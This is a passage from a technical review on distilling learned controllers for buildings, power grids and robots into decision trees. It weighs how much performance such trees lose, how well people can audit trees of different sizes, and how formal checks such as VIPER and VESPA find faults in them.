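A three-level tree was close to optimal on eight of the 13 problems, including the traffic junction, which is the most similar to infrastructure but has only 361 states. The solver can in principle find the best tree, but it could not finish six of the problems in two hours. On noughts and crosses, which has 2,424 states, its tree scored 0.43, compared with 0.80 for the copy.

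Andriushchenko and colleagues report a newer method that is orders of magnitude faster, and *SPOT* (2025) divides the calculation into smaller searches. *In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a search that needs only a simulator instead of a full list of states, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the tree. According to the paper's introduction, some systems can't be controlled by a small tree at all.

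### What a disagreement costs

An exact formula connects the return a tree loses with the states where it disagrees with its teacher. Garrido-Merchán uses it for rule-based students, but it holds for any student that always takes the same action in the same state, if the teacher does too:

loss = 1/(1 − γ) × sum over disagreements of (share of the teacher's time in that state) × (gain from the teacher's action)

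The gain is how much better the plant would do if the teacher chose the action once in that state and the student chose every action afterwards. It is zero in states where the two choose the same action.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. Suppose a tree disagrees with its teacher 20 per cent of the time, but only between setpoints so similar that each disagreement lowers the return by 0.001. The total loss is 100 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.02. Another tree disagrees only 0.1 per cent of the time (99.9 per cent fidelity), but just before a frost, when the wrong action lowers the return by 5. Its total loss is 100 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.5, which is 25 times as much. A disagreement can also raise the return, if the tree's action is better than the teacher's.

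The formula explains most of the results above. A noisy or half-trained teacher makes many choices that are no better than the student's, so the student loses little return by disagreeing with it, and may even gain some. In one of Garrido-Merchán's experiments, the student beat a teacher with a limited training budget in all 15 runs. Copying was not the student's only source of improvement, because a program then edited its rules and kept each edit that raised the return.

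A small tree can store all the useful actions when there are only a few, and its branches then only have to determine when to use each one. Each wrong choice does little harm when the plant recovers quickly, as most rooms do. The simulated robots have neither advantage, because their joints have to work together at every step and a badly timed push can make them fall.

The loss also depends on the variables. A tree tests one variable at a time, which works for questions like "is this line on busbar 2?" Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that such tests generally work well when each variable has its own direct relationship to the answer. They work badly when the right action depends on a weighted sum. Suppose the heater should come on when 0.6 × price + 0.5 × warmth is below some value. On a chart of price against warmth, the boundary is a slanted line,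 which a tree can only approximate with horizontal and vertical steps.

Garrido-Merchán proves that the number of rules needed to represent a slanted boundary grows at least in proportion to B^(d−1), where d is the number of variables and B is the number of levels each is divided into. With ten levels, that is on the order of 10 rules for two variables, 1,000 for four and 100,000 for six. A linear controller of the kind control theory recommends for regulating loops can express the same boundary with one weight per variable. So a tree may be a poor choice for the loops where a simple formula does well. Kohler and colleagues compared some 40,000 policies and also found that no single form was best everywhere.

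Better input variables can greatly reduce the problem. In another of Garrido-Merchán's tests, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Nine rules learned on an 8 × 8 grid also worked on a 16 × 16 grid. Trees that tested the agent's coordinates did as well as the rules on the original grid but scored zero on every other size. However, the rules could refer to "the next step on the shortest path to the key". A conventional search program calculated that step, so it did much of the planning that the policy would otherwise have had to do.

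A chiller plant with 12 settings has twice as many outputs as the half-cheetah, so these results give some reason to expect a large loss there. But the plant also changes slowly, gets a new decision every five minutes and has lower-level loops that smooth out small mistakes, which could reduce the loss. None of these experiments tested such a plant, and the robot results are a poor guide to its loss, which may be larger or smaller than theirs.

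### Failures inside a good average

The grid tree's average was 22 per cent better than its teacher's, but 41 of its 100 runs still ended in a failed grid. Those runs lasted about ten days on average, hardly longer than the nine days of the teacher's failed runs. The published totals don't show which episodes each controller failed, which an operator replacing one with the other would want to know. The tree could have completed all 37 episodes that the teacher completed, or it could have failed all 37 and completed 59 others.

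Even a completed episode can contain a dangerous moment. In one of the three runs that Dmitruka and Freivalds plot in detail, the tree finished the three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so this hardly affects the score. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend hard limits on the tree's actions and a conservative fallback controller, much as proponents of neural networks do.

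The lunar-landing trees show how an average score can combine safe landings with crashes. A tree that landed safely three times in four, scoring 230 points each time, and otherwise crashed, scoring −130, would average 140 with a standard deviation of 156. Those figures are close to the published ones for the tree with 116 leaves. A tree that always landed clumsily for 140 points would have the same average but be far safer.

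Pruning can make this worse, because removing the least visited branches is reasonable for everyday performance but can delete those needed in a rare emergency. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used nodes are crucial, so they measure the reward after every cut. This protects a branch only if the emergency occurs during the test. If one run in 200 needs the branch, a test of 50 runs has a 78 per cent chance of never using it, and the program will then delete it and record no loss. Engineers can guard against this by starting some test runs in the emergency, with a line already out of service or a room already cold, and reporting those results separately from the average.

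## How large can a tree or rule set be before people cannot audit it?

Researchers call trees of very different sizes interpretable. One of the heat-pump trees from the Ghent group has 7 decision nodes, or 15 nodes including leaves. The power-grid tree that outlasted its teacher has 199 nodes. Ringer and Tokic began with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes in total. All three papers have the word "interpretable" in their titles.

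Experiments with human readers have covered only relatively small trees and rule sets. Those that deliberately varied size stopped at 11 leaves for trees and ten lines for rule sets. They identify some of what slows readers down or leads them into mistakes, but they don't establish a numerical limit.

### Why trees grow

A tree can be large because its tests suit the policy badly, even when the policy itself is simple. Take a loop that heats a room in proportion to the setpoint minus the measured temperature. With a gain of 1 and both inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the whole policy is

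u = x₁ − x₂

A tree with ordinary one-variable tests cuts the square of possible inputs into rectangles, and each leaf gives one constant output throughout its rectangle. The number of leaves it needs to stay within e of the right output everywhere follows in four steps:

1. In a rectangle of width a and height b, the right output is highest in one corner and lowest in the opposite corner, and these two values differ by a + b.
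2. A single constant can be within e of both values only if a + b is at most 2e.
3. For a given sum of the sides, the area is greatest when the sides are equal, so no leaf can cover more than e × e.
4. The leaves have to fill a square with an area of 1, so there must be at least 1/e² of them.

For e = 0.05, a tree needs at least 400 leaves, or 799 nodes, to replace a rule that fits on one line. A 20 × 20 grid of equal squares achieves this minimum. An operator could trace any one decision in at most ten tests, but an auditor would have to check 400 outputs.

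For a rule that adds or subtracts d variables, the same argument gives at least (d/2e)^d leaves. With e still at 0.05, three variables need at least 27,000 leaves and four need at least 2.56 million. Part of this growth occurs because adding variables widens the output's range. If the permitted error widens in proportion, the minimum is 20^d, which is still 8,000 leaves for three variables and 160,000 for four.

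Real trees are often much smaller, partly because many controllers choose among a few actions instead of setting a continuous output. If the heater can only be on or off, and should be on whenever x₁ exceeds x₂, the tree only has to approximate a diagonal line. Dividing the square into five columns with one threshold each takes ten leaves and gives the right action on 95 per cent of the square. The number of leaves still grows quickly with more variables, by Garrido-Merchán's result for slanted boundaries. Trees can also be smaller when the plant tolerates larger errors, since an error of 0.2 would need only 25 leaves.

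A plant also visits only some of its possible states, so a smaller tree can be enough. If both inputs stay in the middle half of their ranges, 100 leaves are enough for an error of 0.05. An auditor should be wary of this smaller tree because its outputs in the other three-quarters of the square are close to arbitrary, which is also why plain copying can fail.

### Tests that combine variables

An oblique, or tilted, test compares a combination of variables with a threshold. A tree that can test x₁ − x₂ directly needs 20 leaves for the heating rule instead of 400, because the output runs from −1 to 1 and each leaf covers a width of 0.1.

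*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that allows only the simplest kind of tilt, the difference between two variables. It adds every such difference to the list of inputs, trains a tree to imitate a network, merges redundant branches and prints the result as a short Python program. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. Trees limited to ordinary single-variable tests did not come close to the networks on these games, even with many nodes.

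On simulated robots, the programs matched the networks for the half-cheetah and the swimmer but failed to control the walker and the hopper. The half-cheetah result contrasts with the 44 per cent loss that Ringer and Tokic measured with a far larger tree. The teachers and training methods differed, so the two results can't be compared directly, but a high node count doesn't guarantee a good copy.

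A difference is easy to read when both variables have the same unit. Setpoint minus temperature is the familiar control error, and a paddle's position minus its previous position is its movement. But the fitting procedure doesn't check units. Kohler and colleagues also used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27 units on day 39 after planting, 35 on day 45 and 54 on day 80. The resulting program reproduces the expert's actions exactly, using five tests. One checks whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and another subtracts biomass from nitrogen. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on sensible variables, but a reader who had only the program would probably struggle to recover the three dates.

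### How well people read small trees

The most detailed experiment on tree size is by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They asked data-mining experts, students and other computing specialists about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as birds and fish. All 69 participants did the first task in the table, and 52 completed the rest.

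| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Work out what would have to change for a different class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check a statement against the tree | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property within a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The last task comes closest to an audit, because participants had to search the tree for an oddity, such as the few birds that can't fly. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, even though the largest tree had only 11 leaves. Experts got 89 per cent right and students 64 per cent.

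In Piltaver and colleagues' study, the time people took to answer a question depended most on how far down the tree they had to go. The number of leaves had less effect on answer time, but it correlated strongly with how hard people found the tree as a whole (0.97 across the 11 trees). This fits Lipton's distinction between following one decision and understanding the whole model. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to large trees.

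*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested rule sets with 2, 5 or 10 lines. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so readers could not answer from prior knowledge. Each extra line added about one second to the time readers took to answer correctly. Each extra concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules used as a unit, added about six seconds. Readers also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules named these concepts and defined them separately than when each rule spelled out the conditions.

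That result surprised the researchers, and it counts against shortening a policy by defining terms such as "severe night". But the aliens' concepts were new to everyone, whereas plant operators already know many of the terms their controllers would use.

Lage and colleagues found no clear effect of size on accuracy. They told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed participants down instead of causing more errors. They also excluded 533 of their 900 recruits, nearly all for failing practice questions. The remaining 367 were presumably better than average at following logical rules, and the exclusions suggest that many people can't reliably follow even short rule sets without training.

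Accuracy did fall with model size in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), an experiment by Slack, Friedler and colleagues. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's answer for one input, then its answer after a small change to that input. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would get half right. The table gives the results for 930 responses to each kind of model.

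| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Network with three hidden units | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For trees, accuracy fell as the number of calculation steps rose. Weighted sums and networks showed no such trend, perhaps because their sizes varied less. The results for weighted sums suggest that many people would get the arithmetic of a linear controller wrong, even though it looks simple on paper. An engineer with a spreadsheet would presumably do better than members of the public filling in blanks.

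### The same policy in different forms

Two experiments showed people policies for control tasks, but neither varied the policies' size. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants predicted what a tree, a list of rules and a simplified network would do to balance a pole on a cart. They worked faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to use. The comparison favored the network, because the researchers had reduced its weights to simple values. Participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up on it. In the INTERPRETER study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated policies for the game Pong and preferred INTERPRETER's program to those from three other methods, but the study did not test whether they understood the programs.

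The form of a policy can matter even when its behaviour stays the same. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared several formats by participants' accuracy, answer time and confidence. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured decision tables, but all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats.

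A table did worst in a newer experiment with time pressure. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, had 186 people play soldiers at a checkpoint and classify approaching vehicles as hostile or harmless. Everyone used the same rule, based on the number of occupants, whether the vehicle slowed down and any other signs of a threat. One group learned it as a short tree that stops as soon as the answer is certain, with three tests and four leaves. Another learned a complete tree with seven tests and eight leaves, one for every combination of answers. The third learned a table with eight entries.

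| Form of the rule | Average error rate | Reproduced the rule perfectly afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Short tree | 10.1% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree | 12.6% | 79.0% |
| Table | 13.1% | 48.4% |

The paper's abstract calls all the effects large, but its tables class most of them as small or medium. The clearest difference from the study of business students is that participants here studied the rule for three minutes and then had to apply it to arriving vehicles from memory. This may explain why the table did badly here and well with the business students. Tables are good for looking up single values, but an operator facing an alarm may not have time to do that. The experiment also supports removing redundant branches from a distilled tree, which makes the rule easier to learn without changing the controller's behaviour.

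Explanations that are easier to read don't always improve decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with help from a conversational AI system. Decision-tree explanations required the least mental effort, but the researchers detected no significant effect of format on diagnostic accuracy.

### From 11 leaves to hundreds

None of these experiments supports a rule such as "no more than 50 nodes". Reading time rose gradually with size, and no study found a point at which readers suddenly failed. None of them recruited plant or grid operators. The psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind doesn't give a size limit either, because one item can be a familiar group of many things and an auditor can look at the tree instead of memorizing it.

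As a rough estimate, if an auditor checked a tree leaf by leaf and each leaf took 27.3 seconds, the time for Piltaver's question about what would have to change, the grid tree's 100 leaves would take about 45 minutes. A tree with 1,024 leaves would take nearly eight hours, which is not long for checking a controller that will run a building for years.

Mistakes are the bigger problem. An auditor with the average error rate for that question would misread about 12 of the grid tree's 100 leaves, and one with the experts' error rate would misread about 4. For the tree with 1,024 leaves, they would misread about 126 and 41. These estimates are probably too low, because large trees have deeper leaves, and the grid tree's longest path has 18 tests. A second auditor could catch some of the errors, and a program could check any written requirement.

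Reading a tree leaf by leaf also misses faults that involve several leaves. In the heated room, a setpoint of 19 °C might be reasonable in one leaf and 22 °C in another, but a forecast that hovers around the threshold between them could make the heating switch back and forth all night. Piltaver's participants had the most trouble when they had to search a whole tree, and nobody has measured how quickly people get worse at this as trees grow from 11 leaves to 1,000.

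### Running time and file size as measures of readability

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, Kohler and colleagues (2025) used running time to estimate the effort of reading one decision, and file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

They distilled existing networks into linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique decision trees and small networks. The trees came in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes, and the small networks had two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units. This produced about 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

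The comparison required every policy to be written out as plain code, because standard software libraries run a tree with 8 nodes and one with 128 in almost the same time. Measured through a library, the two trees would have looked equally readable.

The students almost always matched their teachers on the simple control tasks, but on average they did not match them on the robots and Atari games. These averages include students with only a handful of nodes or units, so they don't show that every small policy fails. Letting students control the task during training, as DAgger does, worked better than plain copying on both the simple tasks and the robots.

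Small networks tended to score highest on the simple control tasks, and trees on the Atari games. A small network offered the best balance of reward and readability by both measures for lunar landing, and a tree did for Pong. Some of the more readable Pong policies also scored higher than less readable ones.

Kohler and colleagues then tested which features of a task predicted how readable its best policies would be. The number of state variables mattered most, with 81 per cent of the total importance for running time and 36 per cent for file size. These percentages are rough because the comparison covers only 16 tasks, but the ranking agrees with the leaf-count formula, in which the number of variables is the exponent.

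Experiments with people support both measures for small trees. Piltaver's readers took longer when they had to go deeper into a tree, as a computer does, and their ratings of whole trees closely followed the number of leaves. The evidence is much weaker for comparing a tree with a network or a formula, which is how Kohler and colleagues mainly use the measures. In Slack's experiment, people were less accurate when a model took more calculation steps, but this pattern held only among trees.

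### What these measures miss

Meaningful names make a policy easier to read, but they don't make it run faster. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare two versions of the same tree, one with meaningful names and one with meaningless ones, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.54 in favour of the meaningful names. File size can be a misleading measure of readability, because a meaningful name such as "outdoor temperature" takes up more space than "s[0]", the kind of label in the code that Kohler and colleagues measured.

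The way a tree is displayed can matter more than its size. On the same scale, people preferred a drawn tree to a plain-text version of it by 2.31, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92. The preference for the drawing may be somewhat exaggerated, since participants had used that style throughout the survey. Still, a policy printed as code is closer to the plain-text version, so publishing a tree as code may make it needlessly hard to read.

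Wording also affects how easily people can audit a rule, even though a computer evaluates "not unoccupied" and "occupied" about equally fast. Piltaver's participants were slower and less accurate when they checked a negative statement than a positive one, and this made more difference than the depth of the question or the number of leaves.

Another omission is the importance of each leaf. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top of a tree, where people can read them quickly. For a controller, this can conflict with safety, because dangerous states are usually rare and would end up near the bottom. Their readability measures allow some leaves to be weighted more than others, so an engineer could favour trees that deal with a frozen pipe or an overloaded line in the first few tests, although this would lengthen the paths for routine conditions.

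Grouping rules by operating mode may be the most useful change for a large policy. If a building's tree has 100 leaves and its first tests separate occupied from unoccupied hours and summer from winter, an auditor can treat it as four trees of about 25 leaves and check the rules for unoccupied winter hours on their own. CART does not optimize for this arrangement. It may test price first and then occupancy in a dozen branches, which scatters those rules throughout the tree. The two versions could have the same number of nodes and run equally fast.

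INTERPRETER provides some evidence that grouping can also improve performance. In the Atari game Tennis, where players change ends, no single program of up to 64 nodes matched the network. Kohler and colleagues then trained one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test that chooses between them. The pair outperformed the single 64-node program. They didn't test whether people found the pair easier to read, but a reader who wants to know how the controller plays from one end can ignore half of the code.

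## Does an interpretable controller make faults easier to find?

Engineers accept some loss of performance for a readable controller partly because they hope readers will notice its mistakes. Few experiments have tested this with people, and most of the results are discouraging. Computer programs do better. One found dozens of faults in a decision tree too large for a person to audit, but programs can only find violations of written rules.

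### People who could see the formula

The largest experiments concern apartment prices rather than controllers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The model had a two-feature and an eight-feature version, which predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

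Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so that version was the most interpretable by Lipton's test of simulatability.

The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than participants who couldn't. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the size of the corrections did not differ significantly between the two groups.

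A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. People who could work out the model's price may also have used it as the starting point for their own.

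An operator who approves a controller's setpoints one at a time is in a similar position. Both remedies would also work with a black box, since a program can flag unusual states and an operator can write down the setpoint they expect before seeing the controller's. But the participants were not experts, and none saw a decision tree. The same team ran all four experiments, and there seems to be no independent replication with controllers.

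The researchers themselves had learned from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms. They chose the unusual apartments to exploit this fault, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Reading a model may therefore help an expert looking for weaknesses before installation more than it helps a user judging one output after another.

### People who checked a whole set of rules

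An auditor has to decide whether a policy is safe in every situation it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people a similar task. Participants saw a map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a set of rules for one player, such as which squares to avoid and when to reach the flag, and had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win.

Participants correctly judged whether a rule set was valid 45 per cent of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed the player to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

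Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, but the format made no significant difference. The 13 people who knew formal logic well tended to score higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In a follow-up with 55 people, reported in *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make participants check the rules more carefully. People in two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a set of rules before calling it valid, or a losing route that obeyed it before calling it invalid. One of these groups also learned whether its routes obeyed the rules. The two groups scored 66 and 67 per cent, and the group that drew nothing scored 62 per cent, but the differences were not significant. This version had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

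These rules are harder to audit than a small decision tree in one respect, because they permit many plans, whereas a tree gives a single action in each state. But an auditor of a tree still has to work out, over hundreds of steps, how the plant responds to each action and which leaf the tree reaches next.

Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed their logical rules were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people. Research on tree controllers has a similar gap. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* leaves user studies to future work.

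### Control rooms

No published experiment seems to have tested whether plant or grid operators find more faults in a readable learned controller than in a neural one. The closest work concerns what operators see on their screens. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three studies in which licensed nuclear crews used full-scale simulators with displays that showed more of what the plant's automation was doing. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to test AI suggestions about the cause of a failure, not a readable controller.

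Evidence on such displays is mixed. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a prominent design framework for showing people what automation is doing and why. Most of the tests involved military tasks. Performance only sometimes improved as the framework predicts, and the effects on people's awareness of the situation were small or absent.

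Skraaning and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which an automatic function was designed to work in the background, out of the pilots' view. The accidents are a strong argument for telling operators what automation exists and what it is doing, but they provide less evidence about whether operators need to read its decision rule.

### A box for every leaf

A program can check a tree without the lapses of attention that people have. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf defines a box, which is a range for every input. In the heated room's tree, one path requires a price above 0.30 and a room temperature of at least 19.5 °C, and ends in a setpoint of 19 °C. Its box contains all such prices and temperatures, with any forecast.

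Suppose the setpoint must be higher than the room temperature whenever the room is below 19 °C. This box contains no rooms that cold, so its leaf satisfies the rule. The other leaf for expensive hours covers rooms below 19.5 °C and sets 20 °C, so it also satisfies the rule. The two leaves for cheap hours each cover all room temperatures, but the rule applies only below 19 °C, where their setpoints of 21 and 22 °C are high enough.

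A tree with 1,000 leaves needs about 1,000 such comparisons, which a computer can make almost instantly.

### A building controller with 88 bad leaves

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) used this kind of check on heating and cooling in a simulated building with five zones. It started with a black-box planner that predicts the temperature 15 minutes ahead, using a model learned from the building's records. The planner tries 1,000 random sequences of setpoints and carries out the first step of the best one, so its choices are partly random. At one moment of a simulated day, 15 °C and 22 °C each had more than a 10 per cent chance of being chosen.

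The researchers turned the planner into a tree as follows:

1. Take states from the building's records and add a little random noise to each.
2. Run the planner repeatedly in each state, and use its most frequent setpoint as the label.
3. Fit a tree to the labelled states with CART, with no limit on depth.
4. Work out the box for each leaf. If the zone is colder than the comfort range, the setpoint must be above the zone's temperature. If the zone is warmer than the range, the setpoint must be below it.
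5. Change the setpoint of any leaf that fails to the middle of the comfort range.
6. Estimate how often a comfortable zone will still be comfortable one step later.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected for not cooling a warm zone | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected for not heating a cold zone | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated chance of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |

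About 5 per cent of the Tucson tree's leaves were faulty. A person reading at the speed in Piltaver's experiment would need more than 12 hours to go through all 1,646 leaves and would probably misread many of them. The uncorrected tree would suit the missing experiment with operators, because researchers already know where 88 of its faults are.

A tree is also simpler to repair than a network, because changing one leaf affects only the states in its box, while retraining a network to fix one mistake can change its decisions elsewhere. However, An and colleagues don't report how the Tucson tree performed before they corrected its bad leaves, so we don't know whether the building ever entered the states those leaves cover or whether the correction made it more comfortable.

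An and colleagues deliberately made the rule loose, because requiring full heating could make the zone overshoot. A zone at 15 °C with a setpoint of 16 °C passes, even though it would stay cold for a long time.

The published check also has a gap. The algorithm tests a leaf only if its whole box lies outside the comfort range, which in winter is 20 to 23.5 °C. Suppose a leaf covers zones from 18 to 21 °C and sets 17 °C. It breaks the rule at 19 °C, but the algorithm skips it because part of its box lies within that range. Testing the part of every box that lies outside the range, as in the heated-room example, would close the gap. Until someone does that, the table doesn't support the paper's claim of a 100 per cent guarantee for zones that are too cold or too warm.

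### How much energy the tree saved

An and colleagues report that their tree's energy savings over the building's default controller were 68.4 per cent larger than those of CLUE, the best earlier method. CLUE is a black-box planner that takes its model's uncertainty into account.

| Saving in one simulated January | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |
| Decision tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
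| Extra saving from the tree | 20.0 kWh | 39.3 kWh |
| Extra saving as a share of CLUE's | 15% | 121% |

The headline figure is roughly the average of 15 and 121 per cent, and it is high mainly because CLUE saved so little in Tucson. Combining the two cities gives an extra saving of 37 per cent. At the heated room's lower price of 0.15 euros per kilowatt-hour, the tree's extra saving is worth about 3 euros a month in Pittsburgh and 6 in Tucson, for a building of 463 square metres.

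The tree copies the planner's most frequent choice, which removes the randomness. This may explain the advantage, rather than the use of a tree. A planner that ran many times and took its most frequent choice might do as well, although it would be much slower. An and colleagues needed about 17 seconds to compute each label, while the finished tree takes less than a millisecond per decision.

### Can a one-step check cover a whole day?

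The estimate of about 95 per cent covers only the next 15 minutes. An and colleagues argue that a one-step check is equivalent to a check over any longer period. They reason that if a zone becomes uncomfortable later, the state just before must fail the one-step check, so enough sampling will find it.

This argument shows that the one-step check can detect a problem, but not that the same percentage would pass a check over many steps. If a zone cools by 0.1 °C at every step and its lower limit is 20 °C, only the last of the 20 temperatures from 21.9 down to 20.0 °C fails the one-step check, so 95 per cent pass. Yet a zone that starts at any of them will be too cold within 20 steps, or five hours. If each step instead had an independent 95 per cent chance of being comfortable, a zone would have about a 19 per cent chance of staying comfortable through an eight-hour day.

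A one-step check can cover any length of time if every state passes. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 20 °C and off otherwise, and the room warms by 0.4 degrees per step with the heating on and cools by 0.3 degrees with it off. Consider the range from 19.7 °C up to, but not including, 20.4 °C. Temperatures below 20 °C move to between 20.1 and 20.4 °C, and the rest move to between 19.7 and 20.1 °C. Every temperature in the range leads to another in the range, so the room can never leave it, but this proof would fail if only 95 per cent of them did.

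The estimate also depends on the learned model of the building, which An and colleagues used both to label the training data and to check the result. If the model overestimates how quickly a zone warms up, the planner will heat too little and the check will not detect the error. However, the tree's corrected leaves call for heat once a zone is too cold, so uncomfortable periods may be short. In the simulations, the tree also kept the building more comfortable than CLUE did.

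### What VIPER proved

Bastani and colleagues produced a proof with no time limit for a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. Their 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver found a starting position from which it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

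The researchers examined this case and found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action. They added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen travels back up within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to the next descent. Each check took less than five seconds.

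A program found this fault, and people repaired it because they could see which decision to change. The original network did not lose from that position, so copying it had introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had faults of its own.

Their other proofs are narrower. They had no model of the real Atari game of Pong, so they could not prove that their 769-node tree wins. Instead, they measured at only five states how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state, while a program for checking networks took between 12 seconds and more than an hour on a neural policy. These measurements don't show that the tree's action is right, because a policy can choose the same wrong action for all inputs near a state.

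Using a linear approximation of the physics, the researchers proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart for ten steps. They also wanted to prove stability, which means that the system settles at its target. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, although both had perfect scores. The researchers had to train another tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, to copy a classical controller, and they proved this tree stable only for states close to the target.

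### Following the plant for more steps

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended this short, ten-step test with reachability analysis, which calculates every state that a plant could reach. The program starts with a box containing all possible starting states. It splits the box along the tree's tests so that the tree assigns one action to each piece, uses the plant's physics to move each piece forward one step, and checks whether any piece has entered a forbidden region. It then repeats the process with the new pieces.

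They applied this to six tree policies for the pole on a cart, three of them from VIPER, all with nearly perfect average scores. All six passed the ten-step check, but the program could not verify any of them for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these failures to verify may not reflect real faults, because the program slightly overestimates where each piece can go and in some cases ran out of memory. But the researchers found actual runs that failed for two of the trees.

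One of those two trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of including such a start. This is strong evidence that a controller can score well in tests and still have faults. Someone reading the tree would probably have missed these faults too, because they appear only after many steps.

König and colleagues then used the failures for training. Their method traces each failure back to earlier states and starts half of the new practice runs from those states. On the hill-climbing car task, none of the original trees could reach the top in time from every start. Retraining produced a tree that provably could do so in 53 of 60 attempts. Retraining without the failures succeeded in 46 of 60, so most of the improvement came from further practice and repeated checking.

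The pole task was harder. The average number of verified steps rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree reached 200, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. Most runs ended because the program ran out of memory. The pole task has four state variables and the car task two, whereas a chiller plant has dozens. The method also requires a model of the plant's physics, and its proofs cover a limited number of steps. König and colleagues mention a method by Jain and colleagues that covers an unlimited number of steps.

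Programs can check networks in this way too. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), several established reachability programs now accept neural networks, although early methods often greatly overestimated the set of reachable states. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network into a tree that makes the same decisions and then checks the tree.

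### Two readable controllers in one room

Even perfect inspection of one controller can miss a fault that involves two. Suppose a room has a heater and an air conditioner from different suppliers, each with a one-line policy:

- Heating power in kilowatts = 2 × (22 − room temperature), or zero above 22 °C.
- Cooling power in kilowatts = 2 × (room temperature − 21), or zero below 21 °C.

Each is sensible on its own, and both satisfy the rules that An and colleagues used, since the heater warms a cold room and the air conditioner cools a warm one. But between 21 and 22 °C, the heater and air conditioner run at the same time. If the room loses 1 kilowatt to the outdoors, it settles at 21.25 °C, with the heater supplying 1.5 kilowatts and the air conditioner removing 0.5. Over a day, the heater delivers 36 kilowatt-hours of heat when 24 would have been enough, and the air conditioner removes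 the other 12.

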